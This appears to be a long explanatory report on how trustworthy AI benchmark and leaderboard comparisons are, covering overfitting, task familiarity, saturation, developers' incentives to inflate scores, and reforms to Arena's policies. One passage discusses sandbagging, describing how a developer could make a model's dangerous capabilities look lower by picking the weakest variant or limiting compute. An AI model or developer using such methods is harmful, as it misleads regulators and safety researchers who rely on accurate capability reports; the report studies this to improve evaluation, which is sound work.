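Some overfitting probably occurred. In three of the four busiest accuracy contests, the gaps between public and final scores were larger than chance alone would easily produce. The gaps were most unusual among the top entries and least unusual among teams' first submissions, as we would expect from overfitting. But with well over 100,000 answers, even a gap too small to matter to someone choosing a model can be distinguished from chance.

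Real competitors overfit much less than an attacker could, for at least two plausible reasons. Many may use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their last good one. Blum and Hardt pointed out that these competitors are in effect applying the Ladder to themselves. Competitors also submit trained models rather than arbitrary lists of answers, and models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer lucky differences to exploit. Recht and colleagues found little evidence for preferring one explanation to the other.

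This history is only partly reassuring about language models. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 questions as reasonable protection against overfitting, while DeepSWE has 113 tasks. Kaggle's competitors also saw only an overall score, whereas a developer running a public benchmark can see which questions its model failed. The closest equivalent to the ImageNet study is GSM1k, where the leading models of 2024 lost little or no accuracy on newly written school mathematics problems. Nobody has run a comparable check on the long agent tasks that now dominate launch announcements.

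### When the order can be trusted and the score cannot

Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder and took part in the Kaggle study, is now a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) acknowledges the familiar complaints that benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming and transfer poorly to the real world. But Hardt also wants to explain why the field made so much progress by competing on benchmarks.

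In *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that rankings carry over from one test to another much better than scores do. Models that did well on CIFAR-10 generally also did well on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order held on many other sets of images. Researchers also created "ImageNot", a collection of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise resembled it as little as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. It was therefore fairly safe to claim that one design was better than another, although an accuracy figure such as 83% applied only to the set of images it was measured on.

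In these comparisons, every design learned from the same training images, and every test measured one task. Developers of language models, by contrast, train them on different and mostly secret collections of text, so a model may lead because its training included more material like the test. Many language model rankings also combine dozens of tasks, and Hardt warns that adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the leaders. Rankings with more varied tasks are more sensitive to irrelevant changes of this kind.

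The third problem Hardt sees is grading. As models overtake the people who would mark their answers, testers increasingly use other models as judges, and these tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct this bias with a sample of human-checked answers. But if the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human-checked answers would.

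In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* summed up Hardt's view by saying that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Of the three problems, unequal preparation has the best-developed fix.

### Practising for the kind of question

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) uses "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of what a test will ask. For example, a developer might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data because MMLU is a multiple-choice exam. The researchers do not consider this malpractice, much as nobody blames a student for practising on old exam papers. But it still distorts comparisons, because a weaker model trained this way can outscore a stronger one that was not.

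The effect can also exaggerate progress. Newer models seemed to score higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computing. A chart the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems published with the study shows that this advantage disappeared after the researchers adjusted for training on the test task.

In the proposed correction, called train-before-test, a tester trains every model in the same way on a benchmark's practice questions before running the test. Zhang (2026), one of the researchers behind the method, describes a trial with 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. The trial measured agreement between benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.52 before the correction. It rose to 0.76 afterwards, according to Papernotes' *Train-before-Test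 Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, a summary of the study. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ordered about 24% of model pairs differently on average before the correction and about 12% after it.

Suitable practice questions can be hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that MMLU's official practice material is mostly reading comprehension, while the exam tests general knowledge. When they trained the same small model on 1,000 examples from one of four collections, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection they used.

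Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question to learn what an answer should look like. It then answers the test questions repeatedly, without being shown the correct answers, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches its most common one. The choice of the first question changed the mathematics score by less than a point. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them this way on half of the test and scored them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

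They then applied the method to versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, that other teams had trained further. Those teams had reported that their versions beat the original by an average of 27 points. Once all the models had been trained for the task, the gap almost vanished, so much of the apparent gain in reasoning had come from familiarity with the task. One exception was a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept a lead.

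A model can also score below its ability because the test is unfamiliar. Wang and Heckel found that models that initially scored poorly on a test of diagnosing patients from their records reached an accuracy comparable to doctors' after the same kind of practice.

The corrected score is meant to show how good a model could become, which matters to a research team choosing one to train further. The uncorrected score is more useful to a customer who will use the model as sold, since the customer benefits from the practice the developer has already given it. Outsiders can apply the correction only to models they can train, which rules out many of the leading ones. Greater agreement between benchmarks after the correction doesn't prove that the new ranking is right, because the benchmarks could share a fault.

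### Sixty benchmarks and their leading scores

Saturation is another way for a test to wear out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it in 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one, they divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap. If R is the result, their saturation index is

e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers call high saturation.

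That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. Benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, so to stop the largest from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. This meant treating a test of 500 questions as if it had about 22. If the leader scores 80% on such a test and the fifth model scores 72.5%, the index is just over 0.7, but by the ordinary formula that gap is 2.8 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. When the researchers used the full number of questions, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order of saturation, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the study's five categories.

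The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and its number of questions. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the age trend alone could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Those written by experts were also less saturated than others of a similar age.

The study found no significant difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The researchers conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. This is plausible, because even when the questions are hidden, developers can still respond to scores or practise on similar tasks, and models can still improve.

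But the sample included only four private benchmarks. Even if secrecy halved the rate of saturation, from about 48% to 24%, the expected number of saturated benchmarks among those four would fall only from about two to one, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The study also recorded top scores at only one point in time, so it can't show that private tests saturate as fast as public ones.

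Saturation also does not show that scores are inflated. The index rises whether the leading models have all mastered a subject or are all stuck at 20%. A secret test on which every leading model scores 98% may have worked exactly as intended. This study did not measure how well secret tests protect against leaked answers.

### Problems with no answer key

There is now outside evidence on whether models have mastered mathematics or only its tests. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra missed only one problem if the test has 41, as its scores suggest.

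A sceptic could have discounted that rise because OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI had revised the problems, and developers had spent more than a year responding to published scores. None of these reasons applies to a problem that nobody has ever solved, because its answer can't have leaked and training on a benchmark's quirks won't produce a valid proof.

AI systems then solved several such problems. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes how its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer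 checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day.

Models that had only learned to pass tests could not have produced these proofs, so the rise in mathematics scores reflected real ability. The proofs don't confirm any particular score, and they can't be used to rank the companies, because Alpöge guided much of Claude's approach and companies announce the problems their models solve more readily than the ones they fail. Benchmarks give every model the same problems and count the failures, so developers and buyers still need them to compare models.

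## Whether competition itself makes claims less honest

Developers have many ways of making a model look better than it is, but it doesn't follow that competition drives them to it. A company without rivals could flatter its product too, and the publicly funded Soofi S consortium published a contaminated science score through negligence alone. The argument that competition itself is to blame rests on four premises:

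1. A higher rank brings a developer money, users or staff.
2. Raising a rank costs less than raising the ability behind it.
3. Outsiders seldom detect this or punish it.
4. Developers who abstain lose ground.

If all four are true, even developers who would rather be honest face pressure to inflate their claims, that is, to make a model look better than it is by any of the methods described so far.

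### What a higher rank is worth

Reiter, in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, assumes that ranking high was obviously worth real money in 2025, especially from investors, but gives no figures. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Companies clearly pay a lot to learn how people respond to models. But this money goes to Arena itself, and a laboratory might buy an evaluation to find its model's faults without caring about its rank.

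Some evidence on users comes from *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026), which matched Arena scores with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. Models within 150 points of the Arena leader handled 70% of the tokens. But 150 points is a wide band. The leader would win about 70% of votes against a model that far behind, and in November 2026 the tenth model trailed by only 26 points. The result shows that people mostly use good models, which they might do without a leaderboard, and not that moving from fourth place to second brings customers.

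Chance often decides the order of nearly tied models, so comparing their later traffic could help show whether rank itself attracts users. If the higher-ranked models gained more users, rank would be the likely cause.

The best objection is that people choose models in other ways. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited through the University of Waterloo and by word of mouth. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of people they trusted, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves. One said that "90% of my usage is based on recommendation". All eight distrusted leaderboards but were willing to use them as a rough guide. The researchers call this a paradox, but weak evidence is good enough for drawing up a shortlist. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so it is hard to say how much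 some of them used rankings.

Rank mattered more to the researchers when they published. All three language processing specialists said that reviewers expected comparisons with the best models available. The researchers in human–computer interaction and in systems and privacy reported no such pressure. At least in some fields, a leading model can therefore be included in other researchers' papers for comparison.

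A sample of eight students and junior researchers can't tell us much about corporate buyers or investors. Leaderboards may also influence people who never look at them, if a colleague recommends a model they found on one. None of this work covered recruitment. It's reasonable to believe that ranking near the top is valuable, but we don't know how much one extra place is worth.

### How cheaply a rank can rise

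Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, estimated how much training on test-specific material a model needs to overtake a better one. Using size as a stand-in for ability, they trained each of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on practice material for Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. From curves fitted to the results, they calculated that as few as 18 training steps, or 144 examples, would lift one model above the next better one.

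This overtaking required the fewest practice steps of any in the family, assuming that the better model did no extra practice. Once every model had received the same 3,000 steps of practice, any overtaking would have taken at least another 384,668 steps. This also supports the best objection to the premise, which is that practice has diminishing returns, so if the leading developers have already tuned their models heavily, a little more practice will no longer gain them much.

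On a leaderboard ranked by votes, a developer may be able to raise a model's rank without changing the model. Fleisig and colleagues simulated adding ten copies of another, carefully chosen model to Arena data. This typically raised the favoured model by one to seven places, and it took one model from 19th to fourth. A site's operator would probably notice ten copies of the same model. Developers' incentives to enter extra models also shrink as votes accumulate, according to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026).

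Cheap tricks matter less if the ablest competitors have better ways to win. Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, modelled a contest in which a competitor's average performance is

μ = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

Creative effort, a, helps people with greater ability, θ, more. Routine effort, b, helps everyone equally, and helps more when the AI tools, γ, are better. The contest organizer wants creative effort but sees only the total. In the model, competition leads weaker contestants, but not stronger ones, to put more into routine work than they would on their own. If AI tools become good enough, everyone relies on routine work and the results no longer show who is able.

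The researchers compared the model with nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle's prediction contests. Stronger contestants put in about 50% more creative effort than weaker ones, but about the same routine effort. This fits the model but doesn't test its claim about competition, because the study had no comparison group working without rivals. Also, routine work, such as trying many settings, isn't dishonest.

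If AI companies behaved like these contestants, those that were behind would inflate their claims the most. Meta's conduct with Llama 4 fits that pattern, but OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 comparison does not, because Astra was already far ahead of its rivals in the standard harness when OpenAI chose the more flattering figure.

### Who gets caught

Outsiders have exposed problems with many claims. Testers noticed within days that the version of Maverick Meta had ranked was not the one people could download, and Epoch AI ran its own evaluation of o3. Reiter describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter calls this gaming by OpenAI, but allows that the company's changes to the procedure could perhaps be justified.

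Rivals have a reason to look for faults in each other's claims, as OpenAI's employees did with the Grok 3 chart. Customers who try a model on their own work will find out whether it can do that work, whatever its rank. Developers themselves sometimes expose tests that make models look better than they are, as OpenAI did when it retired the coding benchmark it had built.

Nobody can tell from these cases how often inflated claims go undetected. The chance of detection must depend on how the claim was inflated. Anyone can test a model with public weights, but the highest score among ten private variants looks like any other score. Singh and colleagues found Meta's private variants only by questioning anonymous models for three months.

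Checking also benefits everyone who reads the result, so no single buyer has much reason to pay for it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito, Zhang and Ansari, 2026) argues that private benchmark makers invest too little in making their tests valid.

Exposure can do a company serious harm. According to LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved in the Llama 4 results, and distrust of Meta's scores outlasted the model. But the evidence in that case was unusually clear. A company that has merely chosen a generous harness can usually defend its choice, and readers may never agree that it did anything wrong.

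### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how the chance of detection and the size of the punishment together affect the incentive to inflate claims. Suppose two developers have equally good models and compete for a prize worth V. Inflating a claim costs k. The developers share the prize if both report honestly or both inflate, and if only one inflates, it wins the whole prize. However, outsiders expose each inflated claim independently with probability d. An exposed developer gets none of the prize and loses a further L in trust and future sales. Its rival takes the whole prize, unless the rival is exposed too.

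Against an honest rival, a developer earns V/2 by being honest and, on average,

(1 − d)V − dL − k

by inflating. Honesty therefore pays better when

d > (V/2 − k) / (V + L)

If the prize is $100 million, the cost is $2 million and the loss on exposure is $100 million, the threshold chance of detection is 48/200, or 24%. The table shows a developer's average earnings at one chance of detection below that threshold and one above it.

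| Developer's report | Rival's report | 10% chance of detection | 30% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 50 | 50 |
| Inflated | Honest | 78 | 38 |
| Honest | Inflated | 10 | 30 |
| Inflated | Inflated | 37.5 | 13.5 |

At 10%, inflating earns more whatever the rival does, so both developers inflate and each earns 37.5 instead of the 50 they could have had. At 30%, honesty earns more whatever the rival does. The threshold is slightly lower against a rival that inflates, about 23%, because an honest developer collects the whole prize if the rival is exposed.

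Heavier punishment can make up for rare detection. If a developer that is caught loses only the prize, the threshold is 48%. With a further loss of 300, the threshold falls to 12%, and with one of 900, it falls to just under 5%. These amounts are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the formula shows why people who agree about the temptation can disagree about the outcome, because one may expect a scandal to bring a week of bad press, while another expects years of lost trust.

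The game can also show what happens when more competitors join. With N equally good developers, an honest one gets only V/N when all are honest, and the threshold becomes

(V − V/N − k) / (V + L)

Going from two developers to ten raises it from 24% to 44%, since each has a smaller honest share to protect. In this sense competition does make honesty harder. But every extra rival is also a possible detective. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of exposing an inflated claim, the chance that at least one succeeds is

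1 − 0.95^(N − 1)

This is 5% with one rival, 37% with nine and 62% with nineteen. From 13 developers upwards, detection overtakes temptation and honesty pays.

That result is probably too optimistic. Rivals look at the same public evidence, so their chances of detecting a misleading claim aren't independent, and each may leave the checking to the others. A company that has presented its own models in a flattering way may also hesitate to accuse a rival, because the rival can make the same accusation back, as xAI did over the Grok 3 chart.

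### Whether honest developers lose ground

In the game, a developer that stays honest while its rival inflates earns 10 instead of 50 when detection is rare. Chen and colleagues reach a less gloomy result with a more general model, in which any number of developers of differing ability can pay for extra training aimed at the benchmark. If R is the reward for a rank and c the cost of just overtaking the model above, a developer in place r gains by overtaking when

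c < R(r − 1) − R(r)

If overtaking a rival isn't worthwhile for any developer, none does any extra training and the ranking is correct. If it is worthwhile for even one, there is no stable outcome, because at least one developer could always do better by changing its choice. The model therefore never settles on a wrong ranking, which is a real objection to the idea that honest developers steadily sink in the ranking. But the ranking can still be wrong on any given day, including the day a company quotes it. The model also leaves out detection and assumes that developers know one another's true ability.

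The two theories seem to disagree about big prizes for first place. In Chen and colleagues' model, a larger gap between first and second makes a race more likely, and rewards that decline smoothly make it less so. Qiu and colleagues conclude that steeper prizes reduce manipulation. The difference comes from what competitors can do with their effort. Chen and colleagues hold ability fixed, so a bigger prize can only lead to more tuning to the test. Qiu and colleagues' contestants can also do better work, and a bigger prize gives them more reason to. AI companies can do both, and we can't tell from either theory which they would do more of.

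Direct evidence is scarce because outsiders can't tell which developers abstain. Some do publish unfavourable results, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1's DeepSWE score, but nobody has measured how much this candour harms them.

### What Arena and OpenRouter data show

Raman and colleagues have the most extensive data on leaderboard competition, but they study whether it makes models converge, not whether it affects honesty. In their model, each developer divides its investment among several skills, such as coding and mathematics. Its payoff is its average chance of beating rivals, with some skills counting more than others, minus the cost of the investment. Developers that are good at improving the same skills tend to produce similar models. Those with different advantages can specialise, although a shared leaderboard can still lead them to invest in the same skills.

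The researchers then examined Arena ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, using eight categories of request. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Across 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its leading model, being an extra 10 points behind the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, after a correction for noise in the ratings. From July 2024 to September 2026, the top model's lead shrank by 53% over the tenth-ranked model and by 66% over the 50th. Developers still had some different strengths; for example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were relatively good at following instructions, and Google's and Meta's at creative writing.

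OpenRouter's traffic also spread out among developers. The researchers measured this with the effective number of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with equal shares count as four, but if one has 97% of the traffic and the other three have 1% each, they count as barely more than one. Between January 2025 and August 2026, this number grew 2.7-fold.

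These findings could support either side of the argument about honesty. When ratings are close together, inflating a model's score by a few points moves it up more places, which makes inflation more tempting. But if customers spread their business over more developers, first place may be worth less. The ratings also can't show how a developer caught up, because a model that has learned to please people who ask about mathematics can gain as many points as one that has improved at mathematics. Raman and colleagues say their data don't establish that leaderboards caused the convergence, and they warn that OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic.

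### Motive, opportunity and cause

Strong evidence from experiments and simulations shows that developers can raise a rank by choosing among variants, training on voters' requests or practising for a test. The evidence that they have a motive to do so is good but less direct, and includes the Wall Street Journal's report that Sam Altman wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena. A few acts are also well documented, most notably Meta's use of a chat-tuned Maverick. But there is no evidence that any developer would have made a more honest claim if it had had fewer or weaker rivals.

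Kaggle is the best reason to doubt that competition alone makes claims less honest. Its contests were fiercely competitive, yet Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting in them. Entrants gained nothing by tuning their models to the public leaderboard, because the final ranking used separate test data. Competition is a greater threat to honesty when competitors also choose the test, run it and announce the result, as in an AI launch.

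Someone could test whether competition makes claims less honest by comparing developers' published scores with independent results for the same models. If the gap tended to widen when a close rival had just launched a model, competition would be a likely explanation. Both sets of scores would need to use the same harnesses and effort levels, because differences in procedure would otherwise look like dishonesty.

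### When a low score is worth more

Competition doesn't always reward a high score. A model that is very good at hacking or at dangerous biology can alarm the public and lead governments to restrict it. Its developer may also have to limit sales, as Anthropic does by offering Mythos 5.1 only to vetted customers. A company in that position could gain by making its model look less capable. AI researchers call deliberately underperforming on a test "sandbagging".

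The methods that inflate a score can also lower it. A developer could report the lowest score among ten variants instead of the highest, or tightly limit computing. A limit on steps roughly halved GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's test of attacking web browsers. OpenAI disclosed both figures, so there is no sign that it wanted a low score, but the case shows how easily a company could produce one.

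Customers and rivals are less likely to expose understated capabilities than exaggerated ones. Customers don't complain that a model is better than advertised, and a rival has little to gain from publicizing a competitor's strength, unless it hopes that regulators will step in. Governments and safety researchers therefore do most of the checking. Commercial pressure somewhat limits how far developers can understate a model's hacking ability, because hacking draws on the same programming skills that they are eager to advertise.

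Lowering a model's ability is different from hiding that ability. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported that it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. According to TNW's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

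A company trying to look harmless would be unlikely to publish the 90.5%, or to draw attention to a model that was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. The report was also good advertising, because it made Moonshot look capable and responsible. Moonshot has published the model's weights, so outsiders can check the 81%. To check the 90.5%, and therefore the size of the reduction, they would need the version that Moonshot trained with the cyberattack material.

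## Proposals for more trustworthy comparison

When AI developers launch a model, they usually run the tests and announce the results themselves, whereas Kaggle competitors don't run the final test or announce its result. Most proposed reforms would take some choices about testing and reporting away from developers or make them disclose what they chose. Chatbot Arena has faced the most detailed demands, and because it publishes its rules, outsiders can see which it has met.

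### Rules for submitting models

Singh and colleagues sent LMArena five recommendations before publishing their audit. The table compares them with the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* as of October 2026.

| Recommendation | Problem it addresses | Arena's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants, with no retractions | Developers can publish only their luckiest result | Not adopted |
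| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three per developer at a time | A few companies get more tries and more data | Not adopted |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Open models disappear sooner and collect less data | Not adopted |
| Choose the battles that most reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Some models appear far more often than others | Partly adopted |
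| List every model removed | Models disappear without notice | Adopted |

Publishing every private score would do the most to expose lucky results. Readers who saw all 27 of Meta's scores could estimate how much luck had raised the best one. The winner's lead would probably be luck if the scores differed by no more than the usual voting error, but mostly real if they were spread much more widely.

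Publishing the scores of unreleased models would put developers at a disadvantage, because rivals would learn how their unfinished models had done. Some might stop testing in public. LMArena also has a reason to publish only the scores of released models, since other people can use those models and check the results. This is a good argument against ranking unreleased models, but not against a note beside the released model's score. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asked for a footnote giving the number of variants the developer had tested and all their scores. LMArena had told its critics that it published only the score of the model a company released, but as Willison objected, the company can still release whichever variant scored highest.

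The policy that LMSYS (2024) published in March 2024 let developers withdraw an unreleased model and receive its results privately, and the current policy still allows both.

Limiting developers to three variants would reduce how much luck inflates the best score from about 13 points to about 5, assuming identical variants with 3,000 votes each. But Singh and colleagues suggested limiting the number of variants tested at the same time, so a developer could test three, replace them with three more, and choose among 27 after nine rounds. A limit on the total number of variants tested for each released model would prevent this.

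Arena's policy lets developers test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints", but its only numerical limits apply to the whole site. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. Unreleased models can therefore fill up to 40% of the places in battles, and the policy does not stop one company from taking most of them.

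Singh and colleagues suggested retiring the bottom 30% of each group of models. Visitors would then get worse answers, because the site would keep some open models while retiring better proprietary ones. Arena instead says it may retire a model if it is no longer accessible, has a newer version, or has been surpassed by cheaper and better models from several developers. These criteria are the same for every group, but they remove more models from whichever group is behind.

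Arena has moved further on sampling. Public models now typically have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions to protect the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience. The version of this policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, listed extra battles for new and leading models as examples of these exceptions. The October version omits the examples, so readers know less about why some models appear more often than others.

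In July 2025 the site also began giving less weight to battles involving models that appear more often. According to Arena, this makes the ranking represent all models more equally but widens the confidence intervals. According to the policy, scores also "remain unbiased" however the site chooses its battles. Even if the sampling adds no bias, the bias from choosing the luckiest variant can remain. The new weighting also doesn't change how many visitors' requests each company collects.

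### What became of LMArena's promises

LMArena made its first promise in April 2025, after the dispute over Llama 4 Maverick, when it said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that it was updating its rules (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The current rules address the problem by limiting the leaderboard to models that the public can use, with one exception for models that visitors can already chat with on Arena. In that case, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one.

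The rule puts almost no burden on an honest developer. Its weakness is that Arena has to detect any difference between the tested and released models. Outsiders caught the Maverick discrepancy because they could download the released model, but a company that keeps its weights private can alter its model without outsiders being able to inspect it.

In its reply to Singh and colleagues a few weeks later, LMArena promised three more changes. It kept two in full, by stating explicitly that developers may test multiple variants and by publishing a list of retired models. The third was to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes.

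The label appeared on 18 September 2025 under the name "preliminary". It covers more models than LMArena had promised, because it applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, even if there was only one variant. But it now lasts until the site has "enough fresh votes", a number the policy doesn't define. The label also doesn't show how many variants the developer tested.

A warning doesn't correct the score, either. Arena can list a model once it has 1,000 votes, although it usually waits for more. If 27 identical variants each received 1,000 votes, the best score would be about 22 points too high at launch. After another 1,000 votes, the expected excess would be 11 points if Arena pooled old and new votes, and zero if it counted only the new ones. Discarding the old votes would make the score noisier, though, because a score based on 1,000 votes has a standard error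 of about 11 points.

In July 2026, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Doing the same for every model that competed anonymously would remove most of the bias without revealing anything about the unreleased variants.

Arena also publishes a dataset of its old rankings with their dates, so anyone can look up the rank a company quoted on launch day and see what happened to it afterwards.

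### What should accompany a score

Other proposals would let developers test as they like but add more information beside the result. Ranges of plausible ranks are the easiest to add, since an operator can calculate them from data it already has, and there is strong evidence that neighbouring ranks are often too close to call. Arena now prints a range for every model, but at the same time it stopped giving tied models the same rank. Only one company can now advertise first place, which several could previously share, even if its range overlaps with those of its rivals. Arena's listing policy does not require companies to quote the range along with the rank.

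If developers disclosed how many variants they tried, readcould apply a calculation such as Yang and Chen's. If a lead could survive 13 tries and the developer made five, luck is an unlikely explanation. But developers would have to decide what counts as a try, and outsiders could not check their count. Medical journals faced a similar problem with unpublished trials, and since 2005 the leading ones have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. A leaderboard operator could similarly record every private test, as Arena must already do to run them.

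Naming the exact model, effort level and harness addresses a larger distortion. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points. These details take only a few words to disclose, and leaderboards have begun to include them. ARC Prize lists results from its two harnesses separately. Arena's coding leaderboard has marked some OpenAI entries "codex-harness" since March 2026, and many Arena entries now include the effort level in the model's name. In December 2025, Arena renamed "grok-4-fast" to "grok-4-fast-chat" to make clear which version it had tested. Developers' launch tables disclose these details less consistently, although Anthropic's report on Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives all of them.

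Ganhotra wants coding benchmarks to go further, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would travel with the score and would contain:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which tasks they removed
- any requirements that the automatic tests check but the task descriptions leave out
- the steps taken to limit leaks
- the uncertainty that remains
- a second score on the sound tasks alone, if some tasks are better than others

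The second score, which leaves out faulty tasks, could matter a great deal. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it had judged about 82 of the 500 tasks seriously faulty, and the best model had a score of 80.9%. That model's score on the other 418 tasks could have been anywhere from 77%, if it had passed all the faulty ones, to 97%, if it had failed them all. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, which would have settled the question.

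Reviewing the tasks is expensive, but publishing the verdicts afterwards adds little to the cost. For SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each task that OpenAI had flagged. Ganhotra thinks the expense is justified because many people besides programmers rely on the results. A survey of 100 chief information officers found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it.

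Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and didn't describe how it had chosen or reviewed the tasks. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, advertised a model with results from its own CursorBench. No major developer has adopted the full audit trail. The closest they have come is to acknowledge in an occasional footnote that a model may have memorised some tasks.

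### Questions that developers have not seen

Test questions can be withheld from developers or replaced regularly. Both methods protect against leaked answers and make it harder to improve a score by trial and error on the same questions. Kaggle's use of separate answers for final scoring is the best evidence that withholding works, and some models' lower scores on GSM1k show that new questions can expose inflated results. LiveCodeBench regularly renews its questions, and nearly all of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished. Neither method stops a test from becoming too easy, since private benchmarks can saturate like public ones.

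Test questions are hard to keep secret when a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the tester has to send the questions there. The tester can withhold the answers, but the developer could record the questions and pay experts to answer them. Testers can ask the developer to promise not to keep the questions, but they can't easily verify that it hasn't.

Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions takes a steady supply of money and experts. It also makes scores from different years hard to compare, since even the careful copy of ImageNet was harder than the original. A partial solution is to test the new questions on some older models that companies haven't withdrawn. If these models score lower than before, the new questions are probably harder.

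### How many tests a cheat would need

Combining many tests should make a ranking harder to manipulate, because a developer that trains on the answers to one test gains little overall. How much harder depends on how the operator combines the results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a rigged election in which each task in a benchmark is a voter, each model is a candidate, and training a model on a task's answers is like bribing that voter to rank the model first. The paper calculates the smallest number of tasks that each model would have to train on to reach first place.

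Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average score across 24 tasks, and one model's average is 3 points behind the leader's. It needs 24 × 3 = 72 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 60% on each of its two worst tasks, learning the answers to both would add 80 points and put it ahead.

The mean win rate is less vulnerable to this trick. It is the share of other models that a given model equals or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. A model that scores 60% on a hard task may already beat 90% of the other models there. Raising its score by 40 points, to 100%, would then add only about 10 points to its win rate on that task.

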